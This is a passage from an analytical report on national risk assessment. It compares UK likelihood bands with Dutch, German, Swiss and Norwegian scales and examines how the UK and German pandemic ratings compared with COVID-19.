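The Cabinet Office accepts that generic capabilities are not enough for every risk, and says the government develops more specific ones for risks that are more inherently damaging, or where they are otherwise required. Officials therefore still have to decide, as they did under the colour method, whether a severe but unlikely risk needs its own plan. If they decide against one because the likelihood score is low, generic planning will not be enough for a disaster that needs its own prevention or equipment.

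### Whether low scores cause the neglect

A House of Lords committee concluded that the government's risk assessment was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. It blamed planners' attention to likelihood and the assessment period, which was then two years for all risks. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, told the committee that people easily get caught up in likelihood and forget that some very unlikely risks have an impact too large to ignore.

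A risk's likelihood score depends on the length of the assessment period. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has a chance of just under 0.2% over two years, 0.5% over five years and 1.5% over 15 years. On today's bands, those chances would score 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The committee wanted a five-year period, with an additional 15-year assessment for low-likelihood risks. A longer period would raise the scores of most other risks too, so it would not change their ranking much. But it could help if planners tend to dismiss anything that scores 1.

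The committee received 99 written submissions and heard from 85 witnesses, and its members also read one of the classified versions of the assessment. A better test of cause and effect than testimony would be to compare pairs of risks with similar impacts but different likelihood scores, and see whether those rated likelier had better plans and more money. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the scores cause neglect or whether governments would neglect rare disasters anyway.

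There are good reasons to think governments would prepare too little for rare catastrophes even without a low likelihood score. Spiegelhalter and Freeman pointed out that any one major disaster is unlikely to happen during a particular government's term. Ministers who prepare for it will probably see no benefit, and the public may accuse them of wasting money. Changing the number of likelihood bands in the matrix, or removing them, would not change this incentive.

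The committee also criticised the Treasury's rules for comparing costs and benefits, which give benefits less weight the further in the future they arrive. At an assumed discount rate of 3.5% a year, avoiding £100 million of damage 30 years from now is worth about £36 million today. This makes it much harder to justify projects that take decades to pay off.

Discounting is less of an obstacle for disasters that could happen in any year. If a disaster costing £100 billion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £100 million a year. At the same discount rate, removing that risk permanently would be worth about £2.9 billion today. The Treasury's method would therefore support a large investment if officials believed the 0.1% estimate and had a measure that worked. For disasters like this, doubts about the estimate and the lack of any political reward probably discourage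 spending more than the discount rate does.

Current crises can also take staff away from preparation. In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split its resilience work between a Resilience Directorate, for preparedness and risk reduction, and a COBR Unit, for crisis response. The UK Government (2023) reported that the split had given both tasks more stability and capacity. If so, preparation improved without any change to the likelihood scores.

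The best-known failure of preparation also does not fit the argument that low likelihood scores lead to neglect, because the scores were high. Pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases both scored 4 out of 5 for likelihood in 2017, yet the House of Lords judged that the UK was clearly unprepared for Covid-19. The government's 48-page Biological Security Strategy, published in 2018, had one page on implementation.

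By contrast, the Royal Academy of Engineering describes extensive work to prevent nuclear accidents, even though they score 1 for likelihood. Designers try to make plants safe without relying on active systems, then analyse very unlikely sequences of failures. Engineers calculate how well the safety measures would protect workers and the public, and operators must show that the total risk from a site is as low as reasonably practicable.

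The difference seems to depend on who is responsible and what the law requires of them. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords that the Ministry of Defence plans seriously for things that have not happened, while the rest of government does not. Hargreaves said it was easier to get the managers of critical infrastructure to prepare, because they had either a legal obligation or direct government support. A low score is therefore most likely to lead to too little preparation for risks that no regulator or legal duty covers.

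The nuclear example also shows that it can be dangerous to assume a risk in the lowest band needs little attention, because the low score may depend on expensive preparation that has to continue. Suppose safety systems cut the chance of an accident over five years from 2% to 0.1%, which lowers the likelihood score from 3 to 1. A minister who then cut funding for those systems because of the low score could push it back to 3.

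### Whether a different matrix would help

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method in January 2021. The reviewers consulted more than 130 people and organisations involved in the assessment and collected 17 case studies from industry, government and universities. One of their seven principles is to focus on impact, meaning that decisions should depend mainly on how much harm an event would do and how well prepared people are for it, and less on likelihood.

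In one case study, researchers working for the National Infrastructure Commission modelled what would happen if any single point in the electricity or digital networks failed, whatever the cause. This let them look for weak points without estimating the chance of a storm or an attack. At a series of round tables in 2020, experts tested a matrix that compared an event's impact with the country's capability to respond.

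In other case studies, however, insurers still use likelihood to estimate their losses, and nuclear engineers use probabilities to check their safety measures. The reviewers describe each case as specific to its context, so the case studies show that planning without likelihood is sometimes possible, but not that it leads to better preparation.

The Academy also proposed what it calls a radical alternative, a matrix that plots impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. Officials would work through several scenarios for each risk, list the consequences, and separate those that many risks share from those specific to one. They would then assess how ready the country was for the shared consequences, while the department responsible for each risk did the same for the specific ones. On the resulting matrix, risks should move towards the "high preparedness" side as the work progressed.

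A severe disaster with no plan would then stand out, however unlikely it was. Ministers could also see whether their spending had made a difference. On the present matrix, a risk may stay in the same square for years while the plans for it improve or deteriorate.

But likelihood still matters when money is limited. Suppose two disasters would each kill 5,000 people and the country is equally unprepared for both, so they are in the same place on the Academy's matrix. One has a 1% chance of happening in five years and the other a 0.001% chance. For £50 million, the government could halve the deaths from either one over that period. Spending the money on the first would prevent 25 expected deaths, at £2 million each. Spending it on the second would prevent 0.025, at £2 billion each.

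The Academy recognises part of this problem. It keeps likelihood as a secondary consideration, and says it is still useful for natural hazards and for risks where the country could not scale up its response quickly. It tested the alternative on a flood scenario, with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency. This was a sensible first test, but floods are frequent and well understood, so the trial shows little about how the method would work for a catastrophe that has never happened.

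A preparedness axis would not fix the impact scale either, because risks A and B would still both score 5 for impact.

Another option is to sort risks by what is known about them. The House of Lords recommended a classification by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which it took from the Government Office for Science's 2012 Blackett review of high-impact, low-probability risks. Renn uses nine indicators, including the extent of damage, the uncertainty and whether the harm can be reversed, to place risks in six classes named after figures from Greek mythology. "Damocles" risks, such as accidents at nuclear plants and large chemical sites, have a high impact and a low probability. "Cyclops" risks, such as floods and earthquakes, have a high impact but a very uncertain likelihood. "Pythia" risks are highly uncertain in both impact and likelihood.

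These classes separate disasters known to be rare from those whose likelihood nobody knows, whereas a score of 1 can cover both. The distinction is useful because the two may need different work. For a Damocles risk, the priority might be to maintain proven safeguards, while for a Pythia risk it might be to pay for research and watch for early signs. The classes would have to be used alongside the scores, because they don't show how large a risk is.

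The Royal Academy of Engineering made 13 recommendations and writes that the government implemented many of them for the 2021/22 assessment, but does not list which. The Cabinet Office described its plans in March 2022, and these allow a rough comparison:

| Academy's recommendation | Government's position in March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks separately | Agreed, with a method designed for them |
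| Develop a range of scenarios for each risk | Agreed where this would reduce uncertainty, or where impacts and responses would differ |
| Review risks as often as each one needs | Agreed, with continuous updates |
| Map how risks depend on each other | Exercises planned on cascading and simultaneous risks |
| Stop using likelihood as the main driver of priorities | Would consider a greater focus on vulnerability |
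| Pilot the impact and preparedness matrix | No specific commitment |

Officials mostly accepted changes that improved the existing method, but they made no firm promise to reduce the role of likelihood. They agreed to extend the assessment period to as much as five years but did not commit to the 15-year assessment that the Lords committee wanted for low-likelihood risks. They promised to give Renn's classes "due consideration". More than four years later, the July 2026 register still plots likelihood against impact.

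The government still aims to measure preparedness, though outside the matrix. The first objective of the Cabinet Office's Resilience Action Plan is to assess continuously how resilient the UK is, so that the government can direct money and effort to where they are needed. If officials assess each risk separately, ministers could find out whether there is a working plan for a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band without changing its score. An overall measure of national resilience would be less useful, because good preparation for floods and storms could hide the lack of a plan for something much rarer.

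## How other countries draw their bands for rare events

Governments that include likelihood in their risk matrix can choose how finely to divide the bottom of the scale. The UK has a single band for everything below a 0.2% chance in five years, or events expected less often than about once in 2,500 years. The Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and Norway also ask experts to estimate the likelihood and damage of a written scenario, but each starts its lowest band at a different point.

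### Four official scales

In the Netherlands, the risks are scored by the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), whose members include research institutes and the civilian and military intelligence services. Its method guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), has five classes, A to E, for the chance that a scenario occurs within five years. Each class covers likelihoods about ten times as high as the class below. ANV considers such wide steps appropriate because the estimates are imprecise.

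The Dutch boundaries are 0.05%, 0.5%, 5% and 50%, the same four that the Cabinet Office used for accidents and natural events from 2012 to 2017. Under the Dutch guide, analysts who can put a number on a likelihood may also split each class below E into low, middle and high. For example, a chance below 0.01% is A-low, and one between 0.025% and 0.05% is A-high. ANV used this method to score the scenarios in its *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023).

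Germany's federal civil protection office, BBK, offers a five-class scale as an example in its *Method of Risk Analysis for Civil Protection* (2011). Any authority, from the federal government down to a municipality, may modify it. Classes 1 to 5 are marked at once in 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years. BBK prints a "less than or equal to" sign before each annual probability, so class 1 covers events expected once in 100,000 years or less often, and class 2 covers those expected once in 10,000 to 100,000 years.

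On that reading, the scale has no class for events more frequent than once in ten years. This is odd, so BBK may have meant the reverse, with each mark as the lowest likelihood in its class. Every class would then cover likelihoods ten times as high, and events rarer than once in 100,000 years would have no class.

The Swiss scale is the most finely divided of the four. The *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) sets out eight classes based on the average time between events, each about three times as likely as the one below. It also describes each class in words. Class L6 covers events that have happened in Switzerland before, possibly several generations ago, and class L1 covers events with only isolated known cases worldwide, if any.

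These descriptions are useful for earthquakes and floods, but they could mislead experts about a new kind of hazard. Such a hazard would fit the description of L1 simply because it had never happened, even if it were quite likely to happen in the next ten years.

Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) uses the longest period, 100 years. According to DSB's *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019), analysts estimate the chance of a scenario occurring in that time and sort it into one of five bands. The lowest band covers anything under 10%, which is equivalent to less than about once in 950 years.

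| Country | Likelihood bands | Period | Lowest band begins | Open at the bottom? | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A below 0.05%; B 0.05–0.5%; C 0.5–5%; D 5–50%; E 50–100% | 5 years | Below once in 10,000 years | Yes | Rated A to E by how conceivable they are, then adjusted for vulnerability |
| Germany | Five example classes, marked at once in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years | Return time | At once in 100,000 years | Yes, as printed | No likelihood in the 2026 federal analysis; the scenario must be plausible |
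| Switzerland | Eight classes, divided at once in 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 years | Return time | Below once in 30,000 years | Yes | Plausibility index from 1 to 5, on a separate matrix |
| Norway | Below 10%; 10–39%; 40–69%; 70–90%; above 90% | 100 years | Below about once in 950 years | Yes | No likelihood given |

### A hazard expected once in 3,000 years

Suppose experts agree that a certain industrial disaster happens about once in 3,000 years. Its chance is 0.033% in one year, 0.17% in five years and 3.3% in a century. The next table compares it with a disaster expected once in 100,000 years, which is 33 times less likely.

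| Scale | Once in 3,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | Different bands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1 | 1, if officials include it | No |
| Netherlands | B (B-middle) | A (A-low) | Yes |
| Germany, as printed | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Switzerland | L4 | L1 | Yes |
| Norway | Very low | Very low | No |

If two disasters would each kill 10,000 people, and one has about a 0.17% chance of happening within five years while the other has a 0.005% chance, their expected deaths over that period are about 17 and 0.5. The Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland would put the two disasters in different likelihood bands, but the UK and Norway would put them in the same one.

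Two of the placements are less certain than they look. The Swiss class L4 ends at exactly 3,000 years, so a hazard expected once in 3,100 years would be in L3. In Germany, the first disaster would be in class 2 if each mark is the lower limit of its class. Neither point affects the comparison, because the rarer disaster is in the lowest class either way.

DSB's individual analyses give each scenario's annual likelihood as well as the 100-year figure, so readers who look them up can still tell the two disasters apart. The public UK register shows only the band and any uncertainty line.

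Norway's bands give little information about rare events because their boundaries are spaced by percentage points rather than multiples. The lowest boundary between the five bands is a 10% chance in a century, or about once in 950 years, and the highest is a 90% chance, or about once in 44 years. That is only a 22-fold range of annual likelihoods, compared with a 125-fold range of five-year likelihoods in the UK. The range is about 1,000-fold on the Dutch, German and Swiss scales.

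Even on the finer scales, the lowest band has no minimum. A disaster expected once in 100,000 years and one expected once in ten million years are both A-low in the Netherlands and L1 in Switzerland. Lowering the top of that band reduces the number of risks grouped together but doesn't separate those that remain in it.

### Bands or a continuous axis

FOCP's matrix for accidents and natural hazards has continuous logarithmic axes, so if experts estimate that an event happens once in 3,000 years, FOCP can plot it at exactly that point. An event at 2,900 years and one at 3,100 years would appear almost side by side, whereas a grid would put them in separate columns. If experts can choose only a class, FOCP uses the average value of that class.

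The method works less well for the rarest events. L1 has no lower limit, so it has no average until somebody decides where it ends, and FOCP doesn't state what value it uses. A continuous axis separates very rare risks only if experts give specific estimates for them.

The impact axis has a similar weakness. It shows total damage in Swiss francs, and FOCP counts each death as 7.4 million francs. But experts estimate much of the damage in classes, and the top class for deaths covers everything above 10,000. A disaster with 20,000 deaths therefore falls in the same class as one with 2 million, even though a scale in francs could in principle separate them, unlike a five-point impact score.

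An exact point can also suggest that the experts know more than they do. If their estimate of once in 3,000 years could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure lies between once in 300 years and once in 30,000. That range covers four whole Swiss classes and overlaps three of the five Dutch ones.

The offices disagree about how well likelihood can be estimated. FOCP writes that experts can estimate the likelihood of natural and technological hazards very precisely, although it admits that estimates for more obscure hazards depend heavily on assumptions. DSB writes that most of the events it analyses are so rare that giving a statistical likelihood would be impossible or meaningless. Both were writing about much the same kinds of disaster, including earthquakes and nuclear accidents.

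Dutch analysts record the uncertainty separately. For every scenario, they choose one class for the expected likelihood, one for the lower limit and one for the upper limit. The limits reflect gaps in the data and disagreements between experts. A reader can see that a scenario is probably B but might be A or C. This seems better than widening the band to cover the uncertainty, because a wide band looks the same whether the experts are sure or guessing.

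### Return times or percentages

A return time is the average interval between events. It suits a country where engineers already talk about 100-year floods. It also does not depend on an assessment period, so the Cabinet Office's 2023 switch to a longer period for accidents would not have changed a return time of 3,000 years.

People can mistake a return time for a timetable. FOCP and BBK both warn readers about this, and BBK gives the example of the Rhine, which had a "hundred year flood" in 1993 and another in 1995. Return times are also awkward for dangers that have only recently appeared. "Once in 3,000 years" implies a stable long-run rate, but experts may only mean that they think the event is very unlikely in the next few years. A percentage for a stated period is clearer in that case.

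DSB switched to the 100-year percentage because it thought the annual figure was hard to understand, and 3.3% in a century is easier to picture than 0.033% a year. But the longer the period, the less the percentage distinguishes between common events. A disaster expected once in 40 years has a 92% chance of happening in a century and one expected once in 20 years has a 99.4% chance, so both fall in the "very high" band.

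Except in a few analyses, DSB assumes that today's climate, technology and society stay the same. Its 100-year figure therefore usually amounts to an estimate of this year's likelihood, converted to a century, rather than a forecast for the next 100 years.

### One scenario or a family of them

In the UK, the score for one scenario can hide how likely similar events are. Dutch and Norwegian analysts have tried to deal with this problem.

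ANV tells its analysts to estimate the chance of a set of scenarios that share a theme and have similarly serious consequences. For example, they would estimate the chance that a certain kind of terrorist group will murder any well-known Dutch person, rather than the chance that one particular group will murder a particular celebrity in a particular place. This gives a higher and more useful number, provided that analysts agree on which scenarios are similar enough to include.

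DSB publishes two likelihoods, one for the exact scenario and one, which it calls the transferred likelihood, for any event of that type in the country. Its example is a landslide in quick clay, a soil that can suddenly turn liquid. The scenario takes place in one district of Trondheim and has a 4% chance of happening in 100 years. Norway has ten densely populated areas where a serious quick clay landslide could happen, and the chance of a landslide in at least one of them is 35%. The two figures are consistent, since ten independent areas with a 4% chance each would have about a 34% chance of at least one landslide.

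The two likelihoods are in different bands, "very low" and "low". DSB warns that readers can't simply combine the higher likelihood with the damage in the scenario, because a landslide elsewhere might do more or less harm. Even so, a planner responsible for the whole country learns more from both likelihoods than from either alone.

### How the four countries rate attacks

Unlike the UK's method, none of the four methods gives a directly estimated percentage for the likelihood of a deliberate attack. DSB's main reason is that this likelihood can change quickly. The Cabinet Office gives the same reason for assessing attacks over a shorter period.

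The German government is more pessimistic about estimating likelihood. Its *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse für den Zivilschutz 2025* (2026), a report to the federal parliament, states that officials can determine the likelihood of war or terrorism only inadequately or not at all. The government instead requires a scenario to be plausible. In the report's scenario, a hostile state uses chemical weapons against a seaport, a railway marshalling yard and a military depot. The attacks kill more than 8,500 people within about 15 hours and injure more than 33,500, far more than German hospitals could treat.

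Even without a likelihood, officials can learn a lot from this, such as how many intensive care beds and protective suits the country lacks. But the government also says that deciding which risks to accept is a political task, and the report gives ministers little help in deciding whether a chemical attack deserves more money than an earthquake.

Dutch analysts assign attacks to likelihood classes defined in words. A scenario is in class A if they have no concrete indications of it and do not consider it conceivable. It is in class C if they have no concrete indications but consider it conceivable, and in class E if they have concrete indications that someone could carry it out. They then move the scenario up a class if the target is highly vulnerable, or down a class if the target is well protected.

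The scale uses the same letters for attacks as for accidents. A conceivable attack moves from C to D if the target is poorly protected. For a flood, D means a 5–50% chance in five years. The definition of a conceivable attack doesn't imply a chance that high. People can easily conceive of attacks that will almost certainly never happen, so rare attacks may get a much higher class than equally rare accidents.

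FOCP avoids this by using a separate index and matrix for malicious hazards, and it tells readers that they cannot compare the two matrices. Its public brochure, *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025*, explains that the likelihood of malicious hazards is difficult to determine. The method document adds that attackers are unpredictable and react to new security measures, and that there are too few cases for statistics. It cites an article on terrorism co-written by Louis Anthony Cox, the critic of risk matrices.

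The Swiss index is the average of two ratings, one for intent and ability and one for feasibility. Experts base the first on intelligence and on similar attacks anywhere in the world. They base the second on the technical requirements and on the organisation, money and training an attacker would need. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, and the index runs from "hardly plausible" to "highly plausible" in half-point steps.

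Averaging can rate unlikely attacks too high. If there is no sign that anybody wants to carry out an attack, but it would be very easy, the ratings are 1 and 5 and the average is 3, or "quite plausible". A probability would not average out this way, because an attack that nobody attempts cannot succeed, however easy it is. Experts check the index afterwards, and in a later workshop they compare all the hazards and can move each one up or down by one rating unit, which could correct part of such an error.

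Switzerland's two matrices show more clearly than the UK's single matrix how weak the evidence is, but a minister has to weigh them against each other. The Swiss approach is easier to defend for very rare attacks, because hardly anyone can say whether such an attack has a 0.1% or a 0.001% chance of happening in the next two years.

### What national assessments do with global catastrophes

A fine scale is of little use for the worst disasters if officials don't score them. FOCP describes significant, major and extreme versions of each hazard but rates only the major one. Its major earthquake has a magnitude of about 6.5. The extreme earthquake, at about 7.0, is described only in outline and isn't placed on the matrix.

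FOCP's reason for leaving risks out is that extreme, rare events can have such high damage values that they strongly influence priorities "without offering any concrete benefits for contingency planning". A civil protection office may indeed have little to offer against a disaster that overwhelms the whole country. But a high damage value is a poor reason for leaving a risk out if the value is correct, and other parts of government might be able to prevent disasters that civil protection cannot manage.

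Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) publishes its reasons, including why it dropped three hazards from its latest assessment. It no longer considers attacks on dangerous goods trains plausible because of the measures now in place. It removed data centre outages because they were less critical than five years earlier, whereas the UK added the disruption of data infrastructure in July 2026.

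DSB requires that the conditions for an event already exist, so that it could happen in the near future. Its 2019 assessment covered 16 risk areas, including volcanic activity and space weather, but not asteroid impacts. DSB says the list does not cover every kind of risk.

The German federal government has analysed hazards one at a time. Its *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2020 bis 2022* (2023) lists eight analyses between 2012 and 2019, of which only the one on a pandemic involved a worldwide catastrophe. The others covered floods from melting snow, winter storms, storm surges, radioactive and chemical releases, drought and earthquakes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government turned to military scenarios.

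In *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023), New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argue that national risk assessments omit almost all of the largest risks and that governments do not justify the assumptions behind their rankings. They used a set of example risks to show that the ranking can change with the time horizon, the discount rate, the choice of scenario and the rule for combining likelihood and impact.

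Boyd and Wilson then considered global catastrophes and threats to human survival under deliberately cautious assumptions, counting only harm to people alive at the time and heavily discounting future harm. The risks still seemed far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest. This result depends on probabilities that are very uncertain for several of these catastrophes. Their point about omission holds even if those probabilities are too high, because a government has to assess a risk to find out that it is small.

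Boyd and Wilson recommend that governments discuss their assumptions with experts and the public before ranking any risks. In Switzerland, that would open up for debate the Federal Office for Civil Protection's (FOCP) rule of excluding extreme events. FOCP leaves them out because they would dominate the priorities, while Boyd and Wilson think the priorities are unreliable without them. Much of the disagreement is about what the list is for. Emergency planners can reasonably omit a disaster they can do nothing about, but not if they present the list as showing the country's greatest risks.

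The broadest official comparison is *National Risk Assessments: A Cross Country Perspective* (2018), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed 20 member countries. It mainly covers governance, such as how governments organise their assessments and use the results, so it is more useful for judging whether an assessment influences policy than whether two countries mean the same thing by "unlikely".

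That question matters for any assessment covering the whole European Union. Member states must send the European Commission summaries of their national risk assessments, and the Commission drew on these for its 2020 overview of the disaster risks facing the EU. In its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the Commission promised a comprehensive EU assessment of risks and threats.

National scales differ even when they refer to the same international standard. The German, Swiss and Norwegian methods all refer to ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, but their lowest bands begin at once in 100,000, 30,000 and 950 years respectively. BBK warned in 2011 that authorities using different thresholds would get different results, and that anyone combining their assessments should take this into account. For example, "unlikely" means once in 1,000 to 10,000 years on the Dutch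 scale and once in 10,000 to 100,000 years on the German scale as printed.

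## Checking the ratings against events

When two countries rate the same disaster differently, a single event rarely shows which of them was closer. A government that gives a disaster a 10% chance has not made a mistake if the disaster happens, or if it doesn't. Outsiders can check ratings only as a group. If the ratings are accurate, roughly one in ten of the risks that officials put at about 10% should happen in the assessment period. Statisticians call probabilities that pass this test well calibrated.

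### How long a check would take

Around 15 of the labels on the July 2026 matrix have a likelihood score of 1. If 15 such risks are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of happening in five years, the expected number of events in that period is 15 × 0.001 = 0.015, or about one every 330 years. The next table gives the same calculation for more likely risks.

| Chance of each risk in five years | Score | Expected events among 15 risks | One event about every |
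|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.015 | 330 years |
| 0.5% | 2 | 0.075 | 67 years |
| 3% | 3 | 0.45 | 11 years |
| 10% | 4 | 1.5 | 3 years |
| 30% | 5 | 4.5 | 1 year |

Checking a group of risks that score 4 would take a couple of decades. If 15 risks each have a 10% chance of occurring in any five-year period, they should produce about six events in 20 years, and the chance of seeing none or only one is 1.4%. Seeing so few would be good evidence that officials had set the likelihoods too high.

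Twenty years without an event is weak evidence that the ratings in the lowest band are right. If officials were too optimistic by a factor of ten, and each of the 15 risks really had a 1% chance of happening in any five-year period, five times the top of the band, there would still be a 55% chance that none of them happened in 20 years. The country would need about 500 years without an event to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the average chance is below 0.2%.

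A single event in the lowest band would be stronger evidence about the ratings than decades without one. The chance of at least one such event in five years is 1.5% if the 0.1% figures are right and 14% if they are ten times too low. Someone who initially put the chance of such an error at one in ten should therefore raise it to about one in two after a single event.

The test is harder in practice. Risks can strike together, so 15 ratings may not be 15 independent trials. Officials also rewrite scenarios between editions, and they have changed the bands twice since 2017. The Cabinet Office published the present bands in August 2023, so the first five-year period under them does not end until 2028. Somebody also has to decide whether an event matches the scenario that officials scored, and for COVID-19 that decision matters more than the arithmetic.

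### COVID-19 and the two disease ratings

In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released the disease entries from the classified assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. For each assessment, the health department wrote one entry on pandemic influenza and another on emerging infectious diseases, which are new or have recently begun to spread.

| Assessment | Influenza: likelihood | Influenza: deaths | Emerging disease: likelihood | Emerging disease: deaths |
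|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4 | 750,000 | 3 | 200 |
| 2016 | 4 | 750,000 | 4 in the heading, 3 in the text | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 3 | 820,000 | 3 | 200 |

The Department of Health's 2014 entry, *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), gives influenza a score of 4. Officials explained the score two years later in the department's *Pandemic Influenza* (2024). There had been four influenza pandemics in 100 years, and one of them, in 1918, killed about the same share of patients as the scenario assumed. Officials therefore put the scenario's likelihood at roughly 1 in 20 over five years. They estimated 15% for a milder pandemic, with deaths in the tens of thousands.

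In 2019 the estimated likelihood of an influenza pandemic fell to 2% and its likelihood score to 3. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), this was only because officials had shortened the assessment period from five years to two. The UK therefore entered 2020 with a lower likelihood score than in 2016, although nobody in the department thought the danger had shrunk.

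Four influenza pandemics in 100 years give a fairly good indication of how often they occur. A standard 95% interval for the underlying rate gives a chance of between 5% and 40% in any five years, so an influenza pandemic of any severity would score 4 or 5 on today's scale. A single pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 is much weaker evidence. The same method puts the five-year chance of another anywhere from 0.13% to 24%, which spans scores 1 to 4. The department's 1 in 20 was a sensible estimate, but its "high" confidence in the 2019 likelihood is hard to justify from this record.

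The Department of Health's *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024), from the 2014 assessment, bases its scenario on SARS, the coronavirus that spread from Asia in 2002 and 2003 and infected just over 8,000 people worldwide. The scenario has 2,000 British cases among returning travellers, their families and hospital staff, with a fatality rate of up to 10%, or at most 200 deaths. Officials put the likelihood between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years, because new animal diseases often infect people but rarely pass easily from one person to another.

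The 2019 version explicitly described an airborne respiratory coronavirus that arrives from abroad before anybody identifies it, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024). Officials again expected 200 deaths and kept the likelihood range of 0.5–5%, though it now covered two years instead of five. They had adjusted the influenza figure for the shorter period but apparently not this one. Taken literally, the unchanged range means an annual chance about two and a half times as high.

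COVID-19 killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, according to UKHSA, some 250 times the number in the coronavirus scenario. Officials had scored a small outbreak that hospitals and contact tracers would contain at 3. The emerging disease entry had no rating for a pandemic like the one that occurred.

COVID-19 was neither an influenza pandemic nor a contained outbreak, so it did not show that the likelihood band for either was wrong. Officials' mistake was to underestimate what a coronavirus could do. A pandemic of some kind was unsurprising given their ratings. They put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3–4% a year, or about one in four to one in three over a decade, and the possibility of a new coronavirus could only raise the overall chance of a pandemic.

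Officials had some grounds to consider a larger outbreak possible. The Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2024), the 2016 entry, said that sustained spread in the UK was unlikely, but also that a respiratory pathogen "could spread widely". Its main scenario had no more than 1,000 deaths, and its more severe alternative was the Black Death, which killed perhaps 60% of Europe's population. The entry included no scenario between the two, the range in which COVID-19 fell.

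### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, describes five major flaws in how the UK assessed risk. Officials relied too much on a single scenario, influenza, and on its likelihood. They planned to cope with a disease instead of preventing its spread. They took too little account of how one emergency sets off others, and of long-term weaknesses such as poor health and poverty. They also did not connect the assessment closely enough with a strategy for dealing with the risks.

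The Inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease that had caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015. It rejected the claim by several witnesses and departments that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight, and called the absence of a coronavirus pandemic from the assessments "a fundamental error" of the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Hindsight makes it easier to see what officials should have imagined, but their own entries included the precedents. The advisory committee they relied on had also warned in 2013 that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of such a disease, yet the department produced an estimate of 200 deaths.

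Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. The system depended on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly. This is a fair defence of leaving out many variants of the same emergency, but a weaker defence of leaving out a coronavirus pandemic, which would have required capabilities that neither existing scenario did.

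The two entries rested on opposite assumptions about control. In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and officials made no allowance for any government response. In the coronavirus scenario, basic contact tracing stopped the outbreak. Nobody had considered a pandemic that a large system of testing, tracing and isolation could slow. Emma Reed, a senior official responsible for pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her.

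Even a better scenario might not have led to actual preparations. From 2008 to 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and it was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

The Inquiry also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood. This is reasonable advice in general, but there is no sign in the 2019 scores that likelihood held back preparation for a coronavirus. Influenza and emerging disease both scored 3 for likelihood, but their estimated deaths differed by a factor of about 4,000.

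Even ministers could be misled about which scenario a likelihood described. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first-day briefing gave the chance of a pandemic as 3% a year and the impact of the reasonable worst case as 750,000 deaths. The 3% was based on all three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, but the death toll assumed a repeat of the worst one, which the department put at about 1% a year. A minister who read the two figures together would have thought the severe pandemic about three times as likely as his officials did.

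The UK government has since widened the scenarios, using more generic versions of both diseases in its 2022 assessment. The Inquiry welcomed this improvement but considered it unfinished. In its response, the government reported that it had strengthened the assessment and opened it to more outside challenge.

### Germany's SARS pandemic

The German federal government based a far more severe scenario on the same outbreak. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the 2012 risk analysis, in which a hypothetical virus called "Modi-SARS" spreads from Asia to Germany. It comes in three waves over three years, kills about one in ten patients, and causes at least 7.5 million deaths in Germany. The analysts classed it as an event that happens once in 100 to 1,000 years.

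Over five years, that class means a chance of about 0.5–5%, the same range British officials used for emerging disease in 2014 and 2016. Two governments had looked at SARS and chosen practically the same likelihood. They would have seemed to agree to anyone who compared only the likelihoods, but one was rating a disaster with 200 deaths and the other a disaster with 7.5 million.

Many people rediscovered the German analysis in 2020 and took it for a prediction. The analysts chose their scenario well, since they recognized that a SARS-like virus could become a pandemic. But COVID-19 provides little evidence about whether they chose the right frequency.

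If COVID-19 counts as the event described, then the event occurred within eight years. An event with an average interval of 100 years, the frequent end of the class, has a 7.7% chance of happening in that time, and one with an interval of 1,000 years, the rare end, has a 0.8% chance. The pandemic therefore favours the frequent end over the rare end by about ten to one. A frequency of once in 30 years, which is outside the class, fits better still because it gives a 24% chance. The pandemic is a reason to raise the estimated frequency, but it cannot establish how far to raise it.

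COVID-19 probably should not count as an occurrence of the Modi-SARS scenario. It killed a much smaller share of its patients, and far fewer people in Germany than the scenario's 7.5 million. Milder pandemics are more common than extreme ones, so COVID-19 is compatible with a frequency of once in 1,000 years for the scenario.

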